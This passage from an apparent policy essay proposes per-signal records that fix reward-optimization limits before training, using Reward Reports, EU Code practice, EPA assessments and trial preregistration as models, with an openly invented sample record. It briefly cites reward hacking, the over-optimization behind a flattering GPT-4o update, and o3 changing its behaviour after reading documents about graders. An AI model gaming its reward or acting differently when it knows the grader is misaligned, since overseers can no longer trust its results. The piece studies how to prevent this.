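*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a report for documenting rewards, to accompany the documents that some developers publish about their models and datasets. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed the proposal in detail in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that developers should keep updating the report for as long as the system is in use, because a description from one moment is not enough when a model changes in response to its users.

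Several of their questions would be useful for documenting an optimization limit. The developer lists the measurements that make up the reward and those it monitors but leaves out, and explains each omission. It describes known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and how its own system avoids them. If the reward combines several terms, the developer explains how it chose their relative sizes. It names the events that would make it revise the report, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold.

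Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback, after corresponding with its designers. They wrote others for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and set up a public repository for contributions. These are mostly demonstrations by the people who proposed the form. No leading developer appears to have published a Reward Report for a current model.

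The form also has no question about how far the developer optimized the reward, which is the most important question for a limit. A developer who trained for 400 steps and one who trained for 10,400 could give nearly the same answers.

### A record for one reward signal

The missing information would fit on a page. The record below uses the earlier best-of-n example with three guessed factors of 2. The names, dates, test details and overrun are invented.

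| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | Reward model RM-3, trained on people's comparisons of answers |
| Harm guarded against | Lower answer quality, as people rate it |
| Unit | KL divergence in nats per answer, measured from checkpoint C-12 |
| Data used | Human ratings at eight values of n, from 1 to 10,000 |
| Data set aside | Scores from a stronger reward model, which showed no peak |
| Fitted curve | Gain = d(1 − 0.2d), with a peak at d = 2.5 and a standard error of 0.3 |
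| Point of departure | 4.0 nats, the lower 95% bound |
| Factor for worst-served users | 2, guessed; the ratings do not identify user groups |
| Factor for long tasks | 2, guessed; all the test prompts were short |
| Factor for untested harms | 2, guessed; the tests covered only quality |
| Factor for gold model to people | 1; people gave the ratings |
| Factor for small to full-size run | 1; the tests used the model intended for release |
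| Limit | 0.5 nats, which allows best-of-3 |
| Effect of other factors | 1.5 for each gap allows best-of-7; 3 for each allows no selection |
| Confidence | Low |
| Approval | Chief risk officer, March 3, before the run; copy to the outside assessor |
| Reasons to revise | New reward model, checkpoint or user group; six months without a review |
| Overruns | March 19: best-of-4 (0.64 nats) for two hours; team discarded the outputs |

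A reader can check the limit from these entries, since 4.0 / (2 × 2 × 2) = 0.5 nats and best-of-3 uses at most 0.43 nats.

The limit allows best-of-3, which keeps only about 46% of the gain available at the peak. But the team can also use the record to see what evidence would justify a looser limit. If the team measured quality for the worst-served users and found that their quality peaked no earlier than the average, it could drop one factor of 2. The limit would rise to 1 nat, which allows best-of-6.

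For a reinforcement learning run, developers should also record the penalty weight, the reward scale and every change of reference policy. These runs are more likely than best-of-n to exceed their limits.

The person who approves the limit should not benefit from a longer run. The European Commission's Code applies this idea to risk management in general. It presumes that a large developer has divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

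### The case against

Publishing the full record would help competitors copy a developer's reward design, but confidential filing can protect most of the details. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, while any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. A developer could similarly publish the harm, unit, factors, limit and overruns, and show the signal and data only to assessors. A competitor learns very little from "0.5 nats" without knowing what the reward model scores. But the public could not recompute the limit from the data, as it can for PFHxA, and would have to trust the assessors.

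Publication could also lead to gaming by both models and companies. Published records would be real versions of the invented documents about graders that changed o3's behaviour, and they could end up in the next model's training data. A developer should therefore keep the details of its tests confidential and filter the records out of its training data. Companies may treat a published limit as an allowance and use all of it, so the record should also show how much optimization each run used.

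The number of records is a harder problem. At half a day per record, a thousand of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments would occupy one person for about two years. Developers could write one record for a family of environments that share a type of automatic check, much as EPA covers PFHxA and several of its salts in one assessment. They could reserve full records for rewards that rely on a learned judge or could encourage severe harm. But one faulty environment could go unnoticed in a large family, so somebody would still have to inspect a sample.

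Separate records for each reward signal can also fail to show the effect of combining them. In OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, a record for the user-ratings signal alone might have looked acceptable. Each training run therefore needs a cover page that lists the weight of every signal and the total distance the model moved from its starting point.

A developer could also finish a run, see how far it went, and then choose factors that make the result look acceptable. Recording the limit before the run makes this much harder. Medical researchers adopted a similar remedy by registering trials in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may explain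 only part of the drop.

Registration works best when somebody compares the plan with the result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found in 2019 that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes specified in advance. For AI training, an assessor would have to compare each record with the training logs. The developer should also file each record with the assessor as it is written, so that it can't prepare several with different limits and later reveal the most convenient one. It should list any pilot runs, because a limit chosen after a pilot is partly fitted to the pilot's results. Changing a limit during a run can be reasonable if the developer keeps the old version and dates the new one.

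The last objection is that a neat form can make guesses look like measurements. EPA has this problem too. It estimates that its figure for human clearance of PFHxA could be about four times too high or too low, but people who look up the limit will mostly see 0.0005. The National Research Council warned that choosing a single value can waste a chance to quantify the uncertainty. In the example record, the entry on other factors makes the uncertainty hard to miss, because plausible guesses lead to anything from best-of-7 to no selection at all.

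Sometimes developers will have to write that they can't derive a limit. EPA found that PFHxA probably affects thyroid hormones, but its only suitable data came from a 28-day study, so it declined to set a lifetime limit for that effect. A developer that wanted to limit reward-seeking today would be in a similar position. It could write "not derived", state what data are missing, and describe what it will monitor during the run instead of setting a limit.
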